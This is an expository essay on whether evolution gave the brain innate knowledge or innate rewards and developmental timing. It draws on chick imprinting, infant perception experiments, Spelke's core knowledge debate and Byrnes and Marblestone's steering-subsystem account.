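# What evolution built into the brain: innate knowledge, or innate rewards and developmental timetables

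## Three things a genome could supply: knowledge, rewards and timing

Cognitive development is how an infant comes to perceive, move, speak and reason. One of the oldest questions about it is how much of what a child ends up knowing comes from experience and how much from the genes. Psychologists, linguists and neuroscientists have all studied this question. Since the 1980s they have also used artificial neural networks, which let a researcher build a learner with a known starting point and see what it learns.

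The question is hard because the young learn so much from so little. A three-year-old has mastered more grammar than any other animal, after hearing a small sample of the sentences that the language allows. Newly hatched chicks also learn quickly. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) describes how researchers raised chicks in controlled chambers and artificial agents in virtual copies of those chambers. The agents remained far worse than the chicks at recognising objects. Since both had the same things to look at, much of the chicks' lead must come from what they hatched with.

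Every learner needs some such head start, because any finite set of experiences fits many conclusions. An infant who sees a ball roll behind a sofa could infer that the ball still exists or that it has vanished. A learner can choose between such conclusions only if it favours some over others before it sees the data. Researchers call this an inductive bias.

Neither side of the present dispute defends the blank slate. They disagree about what kind of structure the genes supply. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues for innate knowledge, but she also expects plenty of learning. Her *Précis of What Babies Know* (2023) describes early "core knowledge" systems that guide later learning. Among her critics, Jeffrey Elman and colleagues state in *Rethinking Innateness* (1996) that "We are not empiricists" and call the blank-slate approach doomed. Steven Byrnes, in *“Learning from scratch” in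 the brain* (revised 2026), holds that most of the human brain starts out useless to its owner, but that the genome supplies the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and the settings that control how fast each part learns.

### Representations, architecture and timing

Elman and colleagues grouped the things a genome could supply according to mechanism. They were connectionists, who model the mind with networks of simple units. Such a network stores its knowledge in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another and that change during training. The researchers' classification therefore starts with the brain's nearest equivalent to weights, the strengths of the connections between neurons.

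Innate representations would be fine-grained patterns of connection between cortical neurons that exist before any relevant experience. The engineering counterpart is setting a network's weights by hand so that it gives correct answers without training. This is the strongest form of innateness one can claim, and Elman and colleagues consider it the only neural mechanism that could encode detailed inborn knowledge of grammar or physics.

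Innate architecture is coarser. It includes the properties of single neurons (their types, the neurotransmitters they use, whether they excite or inhibit other neurons), the layering and typical connections within a region, and the long-range routes that join regions to one another and to the senses and muscles. A region that receives input from the eyes will learn about sights, whatever learning method it uses.

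Timing covers when each brain region matures and in what order. Small shifts in timing can produce large differences between species or individuals. But an abrupt change in a child's behaviour is poor evidence of an inborn timer. Elman and colleagues point to models of the English past tense in which one unchanging learning mechanism is given a steady or slowly growing stock of verbs. The models' performance still changes sharply, in ways that psychologists had once attributed to a switch from memorising to following a rule.

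They concluded that innate representations are rare in the cortex, if they exist at all, because two decades of research on vertebrate brain development had made genetic control of individual cortical connections look highly unlikely. This conclusion depends on their reserving the word "knowledge" for specific patterns of connection, and they grant that architecture and timing might strongly favour one outcome. A defender of innate knowledge can reply that a belief which every normal brain reaches under any normal upbringing deserves the name "innate", however the wiring develops. Elman (1999) partly accepts this, since he counts an outcome as innate when any of the three levels significantly constrains it, given the expected input from the environment. Part of the disagreement is therefore about words. Experiments can still test whether a particular piece of content, such as the permanence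 of objects, appears in animals that have had no chance to learn it.

### Reward as a fourth contribution

The 1996 classification has no separate category for what an animal wants. The way artificial learners improve shows why it needs one. Many minimise a loss function, a formula that turns their errors into a single number. A network that predicts the next frame of a video compares its prediction with the actual frame, computes the loss, and adjusts its weights slightly to reduce it.

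Reinforcement learning works without a correct answer to copy. The learner acts, and then receives a reward, a number that grades the result without revealing which action would have been best. Lee, Wood and Wood (2021), in *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents*, use a standard version, in which the agent learns to maximise the expected value of

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where Rₜ is the reward t steps ahead and γ, here 0.99, makes distant rewards count for less. A reward one hundred steps away is worth about 37% of the same reward now. Change the rule that produces R, leave everything else alone, and the same learner acquires different habits and different skills.

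Evolution may have written many such rules. In 2016, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone proposed that the brain probably contains many specific evolved cost functions (another name for loss functions), which train different parts of the cortex, as he recalls in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*. Hunger shows how neurons might implement an inborn reward. Byrnes describes a group of neurons involved in hunger in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (revised 2025). When the body lacks nourishment, these neurons seem to produce the feeling of hunger, start rewarding the animal for getting food, and turn down fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain. None of these effects gives the animal knowledge of where food is or what it looks like.

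An innate reward is physically part of the brain's wiring, but this section treats it separately from architecture because it specifies what is worth having and leaves the animal to learn how the world works. Innate rewards still overlap with innate knowledge. A reward for looking at faces requires a detector that responds to faces, and that detector already contains a little information about what faces look like.

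These functions can be roughly matched to parts of the brain. The cortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, takes part in perception, planning, language and voluntary movement. The striatum, beneath it, helps select actions based on the rewards they brought before. The cortex and striatum together take up about 80% of the human brain. The hypothalamus, a small region at the brain's base, regulates hunger, temperature and hormones. The brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord. It runs breathing and many reflexes, and has its own sensory and motor circuits. The superior colliculus, on the roof of the brainstem, turns the eyes and head toward sudden sights and sounds. In birds it is called the optic tectum. Dopamine neurons, most of them in the upper brainstem, release dopamine in the striatum and cortex. On the standard account, their firing tracks how much better or worse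 a reward is than expected, and so adjusts what the animal learns. Byrnes places the learning in the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, and the inborn steering mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem.

### How a chick comes to follow its mother

Chicks and ducklings walk soon after hatching and follow their mother. Douglas Spalding described this behaviour in the nineteenth century, and Konrad Lorenz later made it famous as imprinting. *Mechanisms of avian imprinting* (Bolhuis, 1991) defines imprinting as the process by which a young animal's social behaviour narrows to one object or class of objects. In the usual experiment, a chick hatches in darkness, spends time with a conspicuous object at about a day old, goes back into the dark, and later chooses between that object and a new one. *Filial Imprinting* (McCabe, 2026) reports that fifteen minutes with a rotating, lit-up red box or blue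 cylinder can produce a preference that lasts at least two days.

Chicks readily attach themselves to boxes, so a template of a hen supplied by the genome cannot fully explain their attachments. If it did, a chick would approach a hen at first sight and ignore boxes. But chicks do have something like a faint template. In experiments from 1985 that Bolhuis reviews, he and his colleagues Mark Johnson and Gabriel Horn kept chicks in the dark and, at about 24 hours old, put them in running wheels, still in the dark, for two one-hour spells. Two hours later, the chicks showed no preference between a stuffed jungle fowl and a red box. Other chicks with the same history, tested a day later at about 50 hours old, preferred the fowl. Even chicks trained on the box shifted toward the fowl over that day.

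Johnson and Horn then tested which features of the fowl mattered. Chicks preferred the intact bird only when the alternative had no recognisable fowl parts, and they liked an object with just the head and neck equally well. They did not prefer the hen to a stuffed duck, or even to a stuffed polecat, although polecats eat chicks. *Visual Imprinting in Birds* (McCabe, 2019) summarises later work that narrowed the cue to the arrangement of eyes and mouth. If this is innate knowledge of mothers, it includes very little detail. It also does not limit what the chick can learn, since chicks that had already developed the preference still learned the features of a red box. For that reason, Bolhuis accepts "template" only as a label for the behaviour, not as an account of the mechanism.

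An inborn reward for nearness would give a chick a motive to stay close to an object, which a picture alone would not. Chicks imprint without getting food or warmth, so something about the object itself must be reinforcing. They will also work to see an object. In an experiment McCabe describes, chicks spent time with a red or a yellow stimulus and could then press a pedal to bring up either colour. After 15 minutes of exposure they worked for the new colour, and after an hour for the familiar one. It is still unclear what the inborn part of this reward responds to. Howard Hoffman proposed that it responds to movement and that colour and shape become appealing by association, but Bolhuis cites several studies in which chicks imprinted on things that did not move.

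Byrnes sketches how knowledge, rewards and timing might combine in imprinting. In his sketch, a crude detector in the chick's optic tectum responds to anything roughly mother-like. For a few hours, its signal trains a second circuit to recognise whatever the chick is looking at. After that, the second circuit triggers a reward for staying close to it. The genome would need to encode only a rough cue, a reward and a time limit on the training. Byrnes presents this as an exercise and admits that he has not read the imprinting literature deeply.

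The behaviour may not even require a reward for nearness. Lee and colleagues rewarded simulated birds for curiosity. The worse an agent's internal model predicted what it would see next, the larger its reward, minus a small penalty for moving. Each agent grew up alone in a white room with one object that wandered at random. The researchers then switched learning off and let the agent choose between that object and one of another colour or shape. The agents spent more than half their time with the familiar object, whichever object they had grown up with. They had learned to chase it because it was the least predictable thing in the room, and the habit lasted only because learning stopped before they could move on to other surprises.

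This is good evidence that a general reward plus a deadline can produce imprinting in a simple world, but weaker evidence about how chicks imprint. An agent rewarded for surprise would gain little from staying near a motionless object, yet chicks can imprint on one. Chicks also go on to actively avoid new objects.

The deadline for imprinting is less strict in real birds than in either model. An early study that Bolhuis cites found that ducklings' responses peaked at about 15 hours after hatching and had almost vanished by 30 hours. In another, domestic chicks started following an object accompanied by sound as late as ten days after hatching. Imprinting itself partly causes the period to end, because a chick that has formed an attachment avoids new objects to which it might form another. Forced exposure to a new object can still change the chick's preference. Chicks that had lived for three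 days with a ball of one colour reversed their preference after three days with a ball of another, although in a later experiment the first attachment returned after the chicks had spent some days alone. Attachment to a live hen was harder to change. Chicks that met a hen first did not transfer their attachment to a moving cup, whereas chicks that started with a toy windmill did.

Hormones also affect the timing. Chicks four to six days old usually cannot imprint, but *Suppressive Modulation of the Chick Forebrain Network for Imprinting by Thyroid Hormone* reports that an injection of thyroid hormone lets them imprint about half an hour later. Most researchers now call the period "sensitive" because "critical" suggests that it ends permanently. The permanent stop in Byrnes's sketch is therefore probably wrong, though the rest of the sketch could still hold if learning declined more slowly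 and reversibly.

### Present at birth, learned, and located

The bird experiments separate three questions that people often confuse when they argue about innateness: whether an ability is present at birth, whether the animal learned it, and which part of the brain holds it.

Ducklings prefer the calls of their own species, but Bolhuis reports that this preference depends on sounds they hear before hatching, so an ability can be present on the first day and still need experience. The chick's preference for heads and necks is absent on the first day and appears on the third, in chicks that have never seen anything. It needs a trigger, such as time in a running wheel, but running in the dark gives the chick no information about what a hen looks like.

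It is harder to tell what human infants know innately, because researchers can't raise them in the dark. Byrnes points out that a three-month-old has already had about four million waking seconds in which to learn. Sometimes it is unclear whether the behaviour exists at all. Researchers have argued for decades over whether newborns really imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue, since flashing lights and bursts of music also make infants stick out their tongues. Byrnes adds that an animal can learn something without taking its content from its surroundings. He imagines a bird that hatches able to judge a good song but unable to sing one, and that practises until it sings a song it judges to be good. The bird has to learn to sing, even though its genes determine what the song will be.

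A specialised brain region doesn't show that an ability is innate, because experience can also produce one. Elman and colleagues note that brain scans find areas that respond to correctly spelled words, and others that become active in chess masters during a game, though no one supposes that evolution prepared the brain for spelling or chess. Damage to a region can show that two abilities depend on different machinery. Experimenters first discovered the chick's unlearned predisposition this way. When they destroyed a particular patch of the forebrain, McCabe recounts, the birds lost their learned preference for a box or cylinder but kept part of their preference for a stuffed fowl.

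Researchers have not settled where in the brain the predisposition resides. *The Evolution of Social Orienting* argues from indirect evidence for a route from the retina to the optic tectum, which would fit the view that the brainstem produces inborn responses. But *Face processing in animal models* reports that some forebrain neurons in chicks that had never seen a face responded more strongly to an upright face-like pattern than to an inverted one. This seems to conflict with Byrnes's view, because he counts that part of the forebrain among the regions that start out useless. However, those neurons could be relaying a signal that the tectum computes, and forebrain recordings alone cannot rule that out.

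## The case for innate knowledge

Spelke thinks children learn quickly because they start life with at least six systems of core knowledge, each dealing with one kind of thing. The place system represents the distance and direction of places. The object system treats an object as something that holds together, moves along a continuous path and cannot pass through other objects. The number system compares the rough sizes of sets. The geometry system, the least studied of the six, represents the characteristic shapes of things such as trees. The agent system covers beings that move themselves and act efficiently to reach their goals. The social system covers beings that share experiences and form lasting bonds.

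Spelke places these systems between perception and belief. Like perception, they work from birth, automatically and unconsciously. Like beliefs, they deal with things no one can see directly, such as the solidity of an object nobody has touched or the intention behind an action. Beliefs change as people learn, but she thinks core knowledge stays the same throughout life.

The cognitive scientists Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum have suggested that the object system might work like a physics engine, the part of a video game that calculates how things move. The engine starts with a rough three-dimensional description of a scene, including each object's size, mass, position and motion, and uses approximate Newtonian mechanics to calculate where everything will be a moment later. An infant with such a model could run it forward to predict where a ball will come out from behind a sofa, or in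 reverse to infer the most likely values of hidden properties, such as weight, from an object's behaviour. Spelke finds the comparison useful, but notes that it doesn't explain how a newborn or a chick comes to have such a model.

### The argument

The reasoning for calling these systems innate has four steps:

1. Every learner needs an inductive bias to start from.
2. Some abilities that could play this role appear very early, even in animals that have had no chance to learn them.
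3. The same abilities, with the same odd limits, appear in distantly related species.
4. Inheritance from a common ancestor explains this better than the young of each species all learning the same thing separately.

Spelke's critics accept the first step, so the case depends on the evidence for the second and third. The third is also why she thinks core knowledge is abstract. Descendants of an ancient animal may live in very different places, and a general concept such as "plant" will be useful to more of them than a specific one such as "coconut".

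The argument also depends on what "innate" means. In *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know*, Spelke (2024) calls a system innate if it is "present and functional on the infant's first effective informational encounters" with the things it represents. Because the encounters must be "effective", an ability that appears some days after an animal opens its eyes can still count as innate if the eyes could not provide usable information before then.

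### The visual cliff

The psychologist Eleanor Gibson invented the visual cliff to study how animals see depth. The animal stands on a raised platform between two patterned surfaces, one a small step down and the other far below. A sheet of glass slightly lower than the platform covers both sides, so both are equally safe and feel the same. Careful lighting makes the glass invisible.

Spelke reports that every land-walking species Gibson tested avoided the deep side. Rats that Gibson and her colleagues raised in darkness avoided it the first time they were in the light. Dark-reared cats at first walked onto both sides. They began to avoid the deep side over the next few days as their vision improved, even though every step they had taken on it had been safe.

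The cats are especially good evidence, because trial and error would have taught them that the deep side was harmless. Crawling human infants also refuse to cross it, even when a parent calls to them and taps on the glass. But infants are already months old when they can crawl, so their refusal is much weaker evidence about what is innate.

These results support innate depth perception more directly than innate knowledge. To avoid a cliff, an animal must see the drop and dislike it. The dislike is closer to an innate reward than to knowledge about the world, and a fairly simple circuit might connect it to the sight of the drop. A better test of core knowledge would involve something more abstract, such as whether an infant understands that an object continues where it is hidden from view.

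### A rod behind a block

Kellman and Spelke (1983), in *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy*, looked for this understanding in four-month-olds. They showed each infant the same display repeatedly until the infant lost interest, and then showed a new one. If the infant looked longer again, they took this as a sign that the new display seemed different to the infant. Researchers still dispute how much knowledge such looking times can reveal.

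The infants watched a rod slide from side to side behind a block that hid its middle. Once their looking time had fallen by half, the researchers took the block away and showed them a complete rod and, separately, two pieces of rod with a gap where the block had been. If the infants had seen one rod all along, the two pieces should have looked new to them. The first time the two pieces appeared, the 16 infants looked at them an average of 32.2 seconds longer than at the last showing of the original display. The increase for the complete rod was 0.6 seconds. Another 16 infants had first watched a display in which only the top of the rod moved. Their looking times rose by about eight seconds for either test display.

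Movement was essential. When the rod stayed still, infants later looked about equally at the complete and broken rods, even though its visible ends had lined up and matched in colour. A stationary triangle, which adults readily see as a single shape, gave the same result. In another experiment, the researchers put a black rod above the block and an irregular red shape below it, and moved them together. The infants treated these mismatched parts as one object. College students also judged the parts to be connected, but less confidently than they did for the stationary rod.

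These results were a problem for two established theories. Gestalt psychologists held that the brain tends to see the simplest and most regular shapes, which should have helped infants see the stationary rod and the triangle as whole. Jean Piaget held that infants gradually construct their perception of objects by acting on them, but four-month-olds can barely act on objects. Kellman and Spelke suggested that people may instead begin life with the notion that the world contains things that hold together, move as units and persist.

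Kellman, Gleitman and Spelke (1987), in *Object and Observer Motion in the Perception of Objects by Infants*, then tested infants who were themselves moving. The infants saw a single object only when the object itself moved, not when their own motion shifted its image across their eyes. They were therefore responding to motion in the scene, not just to changes in the image.

### Chicks and newborns

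Four months is plenty of time to learn that parts which move together usually belong together. Chicks allow a stricter test. In *Perception of partly occluded objects by young chicks*, Regolin and Vallortigara (1995) raised chicks with a partly hidden triangle, which they imprinted on. On their third day of life, the chicks preferred a complete triangle to a fragmented one. Chicks raised with a fragmented triangle preferred the fragmented one, so the first group's choice did not come from a general preference for complete shapes.

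Human newborns, however, had failed comparable tests. Commenting on Spelke's précis, Giorgio Vallortigara recalls the apparent paradox that babies seemed to need four months to develop an ability that chicks had almost at once. He thought it strange that babies would learn slowly, and with a risk of error, something evolution could have built in. An innate mechanism might be present in newborns but hidden by their poor vision.

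Valenza, Leo and Simion (2006), in *Perceptual Completion in Newborn Human Infants*, tested this possibility with stroboscopic motion, in which an object jumps from one position to the next instead of gliding. Babies about three days old now perceived a partly hidden object as connected. Valenza and Bulf (2011), in *Early development of object unity*, reported further evidence from newborns, and in control tests the babies had no prior preference for either test display.

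This is some of the best human evidence for innate object knowledge. It also answers a reasonable suspicion that defenders of innate knowledge can explain away any newborn's failure by saying that the knowledge is there but the newborn's vision is too immature. Valenza and colleagues tested that explanation by showing newborns motion they could detect, and the newborns succeeded.

A rival explanation is that infants gradually learn to combine several kinds of information, including movement. *Development of Perceptual Completion in Infancy* contrasts this with the view that infants perceive a hidden object as whole as soon as they can detect its motion. The newborn results fit the second view better, although three days of seeing leave some room for learning. It is less clear that chicks and babies use the same mechanism. Vallortigara describes one based on how the edges of objects meet in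 a scene, whereas Kellman and Spelke's infants ignored edges and relied on movement.

### What infants fail to infer

Spelke's case also rests on infants' mistakes. In 1996, Fei Xu and Susan Carey showed ten-month-olds a toy duck and a child's shoe that came out from behind a screen in turn, at opposite sides, and were never visible together. When the researchers removed the screen, the infants were no more surprised to find one object than two. They had looked longer while the duck and shoe were appearing than when both objects were shoes, so they had noticed that the objects differed. In another experiment, two objects appeared in turn from behind separate screens with a visible gap between them. Infants who then found only one object did look longer.

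Spelke concludes that infants track objects by location and movement rather than by kind. This makes core knowledge abstract but rather limited. It also raises a difficulty for the idea that infants simply absorb regularities from experience, since they have never seen a duck turn into a shoe and so should expect it not to happen. One possible reply is that real objects often look different as they turn or bend, so an infant might learn that a continuous path is a safer guide than appearance.

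Disoriented rats and toddlers search a room by its shape and ignore landmarks. Ken Cheng and Randy Gallistel showed rats where food was in a rectangular room and then disoriented them. The rats searched according to the distances and directions of the walls, and ignored even obvious landmarks such as a single white wall. Linda Hermer and Spelke found the same in 18-month-olds, although the toddlers used landmarks when they had not lost their bearings. Adults use both shape and landmarks. But in a room without landmarks, many adults said they were guessing, even though they searched only the corners that fitted the room's shape.

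Shared mistakes are better evidence of common inheritance than shared successes. Different learners might reach the same correct answer independently, but it is harder to explain why rats and toddlers would both learn to ignore a coloured wall. This is still indirect evidence about what people inherit, because an 18-month-old has had a lot of practice at finding things.

The evidence for innate knowledge of number starts at birth. Newborns who hear a series of syllables look longer at a picture with the same number of objects than at one with a different number, but only when the two numbers are far apart, such as 4 and 12. They fail with 4 and 8, a ratio that six-month-olds can distinguish. In a 2023 study that Spelke describes, Giulia Gennari and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalps of three-month-olds who were listening to tones while resting or asleep. They trained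 a computer program to identify from these recordings whether a baby had heard 4 or 12 tones. Without further training, the program could also identify whether the babies, now awake, were looking at 4 or 12 objects. The infants' brains therefore seem to represent number in a way that does not depend on whether they are hearing or seeing.

Most of the evidence about agents comes from infants at least three months old. In one experiment, infants watched a hand reach over a barrier and touch an object, which then lit up. After the researchers took the barrier away, the infants looked longer if the hand still made the detour, as if they expected it to go straight to the object. They showed no such expectation if the object had lit up before the hand touched it. This is a sophisticated response, but three months of watching people may have contributed to it.

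If core knowledge is fixed for life, later experience should not change it. In another commentary on Spelke's précis, Rongzhi Liu and Fei Xu describe experiments in which preschool children and adults saw a few violations of its principles, such as a ball going through a wall. Afterwards, they were more likely to predict further violations, and they revised their expectations about agents more readily than those about objects. Spelke replies that their explicit beliefs changed while the core systems continued to work as before. This is plausible, since people still see visual illusions they know to be false. But she could give the same reply to almost any evidence about what people say they expect. Liu and Xu suggest a fairer test, in which people do a demanding second task to see whether their predictions go back to the original principles.

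### Whether six systems are enough

In 2024 *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published Spelke's précis with 25 commentaries and her response. Some commentators argued for more innate structure than she proposed. In *Concepts, Core Knowledge, and the Rationalism-Empiricism Debate*, the philosophers Margolis and Laurence (2024) accept innate abstract representations in all six areas but find the focus on six systems "too confining".

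Margolis and Laurence prefer to ask what belongs to the "acquisition base", meaning all the unlearned psychological structures that later learning builds on. For an empiricist, this base contains little more than the senses, control of movement and general methods of learning. Margolis and Laurence expect it to contain much more, possibly including biases of attention, rules of thumb for particular subjects, a universal grammar that becomes apparent only later, and particular kinds of motivation. Their view therefore allows for many innate rewards as well as innate knowledge.

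Margolis and Laurence argue that a learner who starts with too little cannot acquire some concepts. A child with no prior way to represent possibilities, for example, could not form the idea of what might have happened, and would see no reason to try. Spelke worries that a learner could instead have too many concepts, a problem she calls "the curse of a compositional mind". The more concepts a mind can combine, the more combinations it must search to find a useful one. Margolis and Laurence answer that even purely sensory concepts allow endless combinations, and that adults can still think despite having far more concepts than infants.

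Spelke partly agrees with them about possibility, but she thinks her place system already provides what they want. Place cells are neurons in the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory, that fire when an animal is at a particular location. When a rat finds a familiar route blocked, it stops, and its place cells fire in sequences that match several other routes. Short bursts of activity called sharp-wave ripples accompany these imagined journeys, whereas a slower rhythm accompanies real ones. This difference may stop the rat from remembering journeys it never made. Spelke adds that such sequences occur even in animals that have not yet taken any action. This is a good answer for possible routes, but comparing routes requires much less than understanding that something must be true.

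Spelke thinks that learning a language teaches children which concepts are worth having, because speakers tend to have short, common words for the concepts they find most useful. She also uses language to explain what core knowledge cannot. If chicks and fish share much of our core knowledge, that knowledge cannot explain why only humans do mathematics or write history. She thinks humans can do these things because language lets children combine ideas from systems that otherwise work separately.

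### Whether "innate" explains anything

The psychologists Moore and Lewkowicz (2024) object to the whole approach in *How do babies come to know what babies know?* They argue that genes and experience interact from conception, so every ability has a developmental history, and that calling an ability "core" discourages people from investigating that history. They do not think presence at birth makes an ability special, since walking is also important and appears only after about a year.

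Moore and Lewkowicz also question the evidence from animals. If an animal raised without a certain experience still develops an ability, this shows, at most, that the experience was probably not directly involved in developing it. An ability in a fish also need not be the same as the corresponding ability in a baby, just as a bird's wing and a human arm have a common origin but different bones. They add that researchers cannot yet test human newborns fairly in most of the six areas, and so depend on older infants who have had time to learn.

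Spelke replies that they have set an impossible standard. No experiment can remove every kind of stimulation from a living animal, because its heartbeat alone provides some. A good experiment tests a hypothesis against reasonable alternatives. She also rejects their definition of learning as any functional change that results from experience, because a concussion from a fall can change how someone thinks, and that change isn't learned. She counts a system as learned only if information about the things it represents has shaped it.

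Spelke has the better argument about what evolution supplied. If a rat raised in darkness avoids a drop the first time it sees one, it did not learn about drops by looking at them, whatever else its brain needed to develop. But Moore and Lewkowicz are right that much of the human evidence comes from infants with months of experience, and that the word "innate" does not describe a mechanism.

Spelke has a tentative idea about the mechanism. In fetal mice, cells in the retina spontaneously produce patterns of activity that resemble what an animal sees as it moves forward. These patterns travel to the superior colliculus before the mouse has seen anything, and may establish or sharpen its perception of depth. Spelke suggests that similar activity might simulate solid objects moving and colliding. The brain would then partly train itself on examples it generated. There is no direct evidence yet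 for these simulations, and the genome would still have to supply whatever makes the simulated objects behave like real ones.

### Whether core knowledge lies below the cortex

The newborns' success with stroboscopic motion suggested to Spelke that object knowledge might be located in the superior colliculus, because she regards a response to this kind of motion as a sign that this region is involved. Chicks, too, seem to represent objects mainly in the optic tectum, their equivalent of the superior colliculus. In her response, Spelke speculates that all the core systems lie below the cortex and send signals up to it, which then supports flexible perception, memory and learning.

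This proposal removes one of the main objections to innate knowledge. Elman and colleagues doubted that genes could specify detailed connections in the cortex, and Byrnes thinks the cortex starts out useless to the animal. Both could be right about the cortex without ruling out innate knowledge, if the core systems are somewhere else.

Spelke, however, still proposes a sophisticated inborn system, in which structures below the cortex represent whole objects that persist out of sight and cannot pass through one another. Byrnes's sketch of imprinting needs only a simple detector for anything roughly mother-like. The newborn experiments do not show which of them is right, because connecting two edges that move together requires much less than a full model of how objects behave.

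The evidence about location is also thin. Newborns may need the colliculus to detect the motion and the cortex to join the visible parts. Spelke knows of no study that has imaged activity below the cortex while chicks or infants did these tasks. Some of her other evidence seems to involve the cortex. Navigation depends on the hippocampus, an evolutionarily old part of the cortex, and her book did allow for "older cortical regions". Number is harder to reconcile with her account, because looking at sets of dots activates the parietal cortex, near the top and back of the head, even in infants. That activity could be a response to signals from below the cortex, but nobody has yet shown that it is.

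## The case for innate rewards

Like Spelke, Adam Marblestone and Steven Byrnes think much of what evolution built into the brain lies below the cortex. They expect it to be mainly reflexes and training signals. In their view, children learn what they know about objects, people and language, and the inborn signals influence what they learn. A squirrel learns to bury nuts and a child learns to make friends because different things reward them, although the cortex learns in much the same way in both.

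### From cost functions to two subsystems

*Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (Marblestone, Wayne and Kording, 2016) sets out in detail the idea that many evolved cost functions train different parts of the brain. In this account, the cost functions change as the animal grows, and learning occurs within specialised structures that evolved for particular problems.

They reasoned that a child gets plenty of raw experience but is rarely given the right answer. A general-purpose method for finding patterns in that experience might miss the ones the child needs or find them in an unhelpful order. Evolution could have solved this with a sequence of cost functions, each of which prepares the brain for the next. An area of cortex might first learn to detect faces from a crude cue, two dots above a line, and later learn to distinguish expressions using signals related to social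 rewards. A duckling that has imprinted on its parent could use that memory to set goals while it learns to forage.

Byrnes has since suggested that such signals come from a steering subsystem, made up mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. *Two subsystems* (revised 2026) distinguishes it from the learning subsystem, which consists of the cortex, striatum and cerebellum and makes up over 90% of the human brain. Byrnes compares the steering subsystem to the part of a tax program that lists which forms each state requires. Those rules don't follow from a general principle, so someone has to write each one. The brain's equivalents include getting goosebumps when cold, contracting the right muscles to vomit, and treating certain tastes as good.

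The steering subsystem can also change with experience. One circuit in the mouse hypothalamus makes an animal more aggressive after it has won fights, and one in rats increases the appetite for salt after repeated shortages. Byrnes thinks of these circuits as simple counters with perhaps one adjustable number each, but the learning subsystem has billions or trillions of adjustable connections and can learn to represent almost anything.

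In an Asterisk essay, Marblestone explains that evolution would need many rewards because a reward for surviving or reproducing would come too late to teach a young animal anything. Animals therefore need earlier rewards, including rewards for play and exploration, which may not become useful until years later.

Leopold and Averbeck (2022), in *Self-tuition as an essential design feature of the brain*, describe a similar arrangement. They call the hypothalamus the tutor and the telencephalon, which includes the cortex and striatum, the student. The hypothalamus drives a young animal to feed, play and explore. These behaviours keep the animal alive and give the telencephalon experiences to learn from. In principle, the hypothalamus could do this just by causing the right behaviour, but nerve fibres also connect it to the telencephalon, so it can influence learning more directly.

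In the 2025 interview *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Marblestone told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI researchers had neglected the role of loss functions because they like mathematically simple ones, such as predicting the next word. He suggested that the brain has many loss functions, "turned on at different stages of development".

### From a skittering shape to the word "spider"

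An inborn reward for eating is easy to imagine because the mouth can detect sugar, but it is harder to see how evolution could make people afraid when someone tells them there is a spider on their back. If the cortex learns from scratch, the neurons that come to represent spiders will differ from person to person, so the genome cannot specify a connection from those neurons to a fear response.

Byrnes's solution starts with the fact that the brain processes sensory input twice. The visual cortex learns to find patterns in what the eyes see, while the superior colliculus analyses the same scene with circuits that the genome can wire in advance. Taste and smell also reach both subsystems. Byrnes thinks an animal needs both, though some writers see the duplication as clumsy design. Inborn detectors can trigger the right response the first time. Mice, for example, seem to have a brainstem circuit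 that detects a dark shape expanding overhead, like a swooping bird, and connects directly to a circuit for running away. Learned detectors can recognise things evolution could not have anticipated, such as the smell of one particular tree.

Byrnes and Marblestone both use the example of a spider. In rough outline, something small and dark moves quickly toward a child, an innate detector responds, and the child flinches. The detector is crude, so it also responds to centipedes and may miss a spider that sits still. The flinch counts as a punishment, so the child learns to avoid whatever led to it, but has not yet learned to fear the word "spider".

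Meanwhile, other neurons are learning to predict the flinch. Byrnes thinks they are mostly in the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain that is important for fear, and in nearby parts of the striatum. They receive signals from the cortex about what the child is seeing, hearing and thinking. A standard rule for this kind of learning is

Δwᵢ = η(s − p)xᵢ

Here xᵢ is how active input i was just beforehand, Δwᵢ is the change in the strength of its connection, s is the response that occurred, p is the predicted response, and η sets the speed of learning. If the child flinches unexpectedly, s is greater than p, and the connection from every active input gets stronger. Connections from inputs that were active by coincidence weaken later, when those inputs are active and no flinch follows.

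After a few encounters, the predictor's strongest inputs will probably include neurons that represent spiders and their webs. As the child learns what "spider" means, the word comes to activate some of the same neurons. When someone then mentions a spider on the child's back, the predictor responds, and its output can set off the inborn reaction, even if the child has never heard the word during a frightening experience. The original detector is still just as crude, but the fear generalises because the cortex has learned a general concept.

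Under this rule, false alarms should gradually remove the fear, because s would be zero whenever there was no spider. Two features of Byrnes's account in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* would slow this down. The predictor's output can trigger the response it predicts, which makes the prediction come true. Byrnes also thinks that the predictor stops learning while people are imagining or remembering things. The rule would also make a singer frightening if a spider appeared while someone was daydreaming about the singer. To prevent this, Byrnes proposes that the detector forces attention onto the spider, so that the neurons active during learning are the relevant ones.

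He suggests that the brain has perhaps hundreds or thousands of these predictors, each for a different inborn response. Laughter might begin as a response to mild danger in a safe situation, such as tickling. A predictor could then extend it to jokes, which no inborn detector could recognise.

Songbirds provide good evidence that a brain can calculate rewards from a learned memory. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times. Marblestone describes how its dopamine neurons signal whether each note is closer to or further from the memorised song, and how these error signals fade when the bird sings to a mate. The genome could not have contained that particular song. However, this does not show that the brain uses the kind of predictor Byrnes describes. There is also evidence that brains use many separate training signals. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of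 dopamine neuron, and each kind signals to its own part of the mushroom body, where flies learn associations.

### Whether the cortex learns from scratch

This elaborate mechanism is necessary only if the cortex starts without usable knowledge. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes argues that it does, partly because different cortical areas are similar. Areas vary in their thickness, connections and number of layers, but he thinks that anyone who fully understood one would be well on the way to understanding the others. There are also intermediate forms between the three-layered and six-layered cortex, and it is hard to see how these could work if the two ran unrelated programs. A single learning method could still let the cortex handle vision, movement, planning and language if each area had different inputs and training signals, just as one type of artificial network can learn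 to produce text, images or robot movements.

But cortical areas with similar machinery might still hold different content if they start with different patterns of connection, just as two identical computer chips can leave the factory with different programs stored on them. The genome would have to specify those patterns, which may require more information than it can carry.

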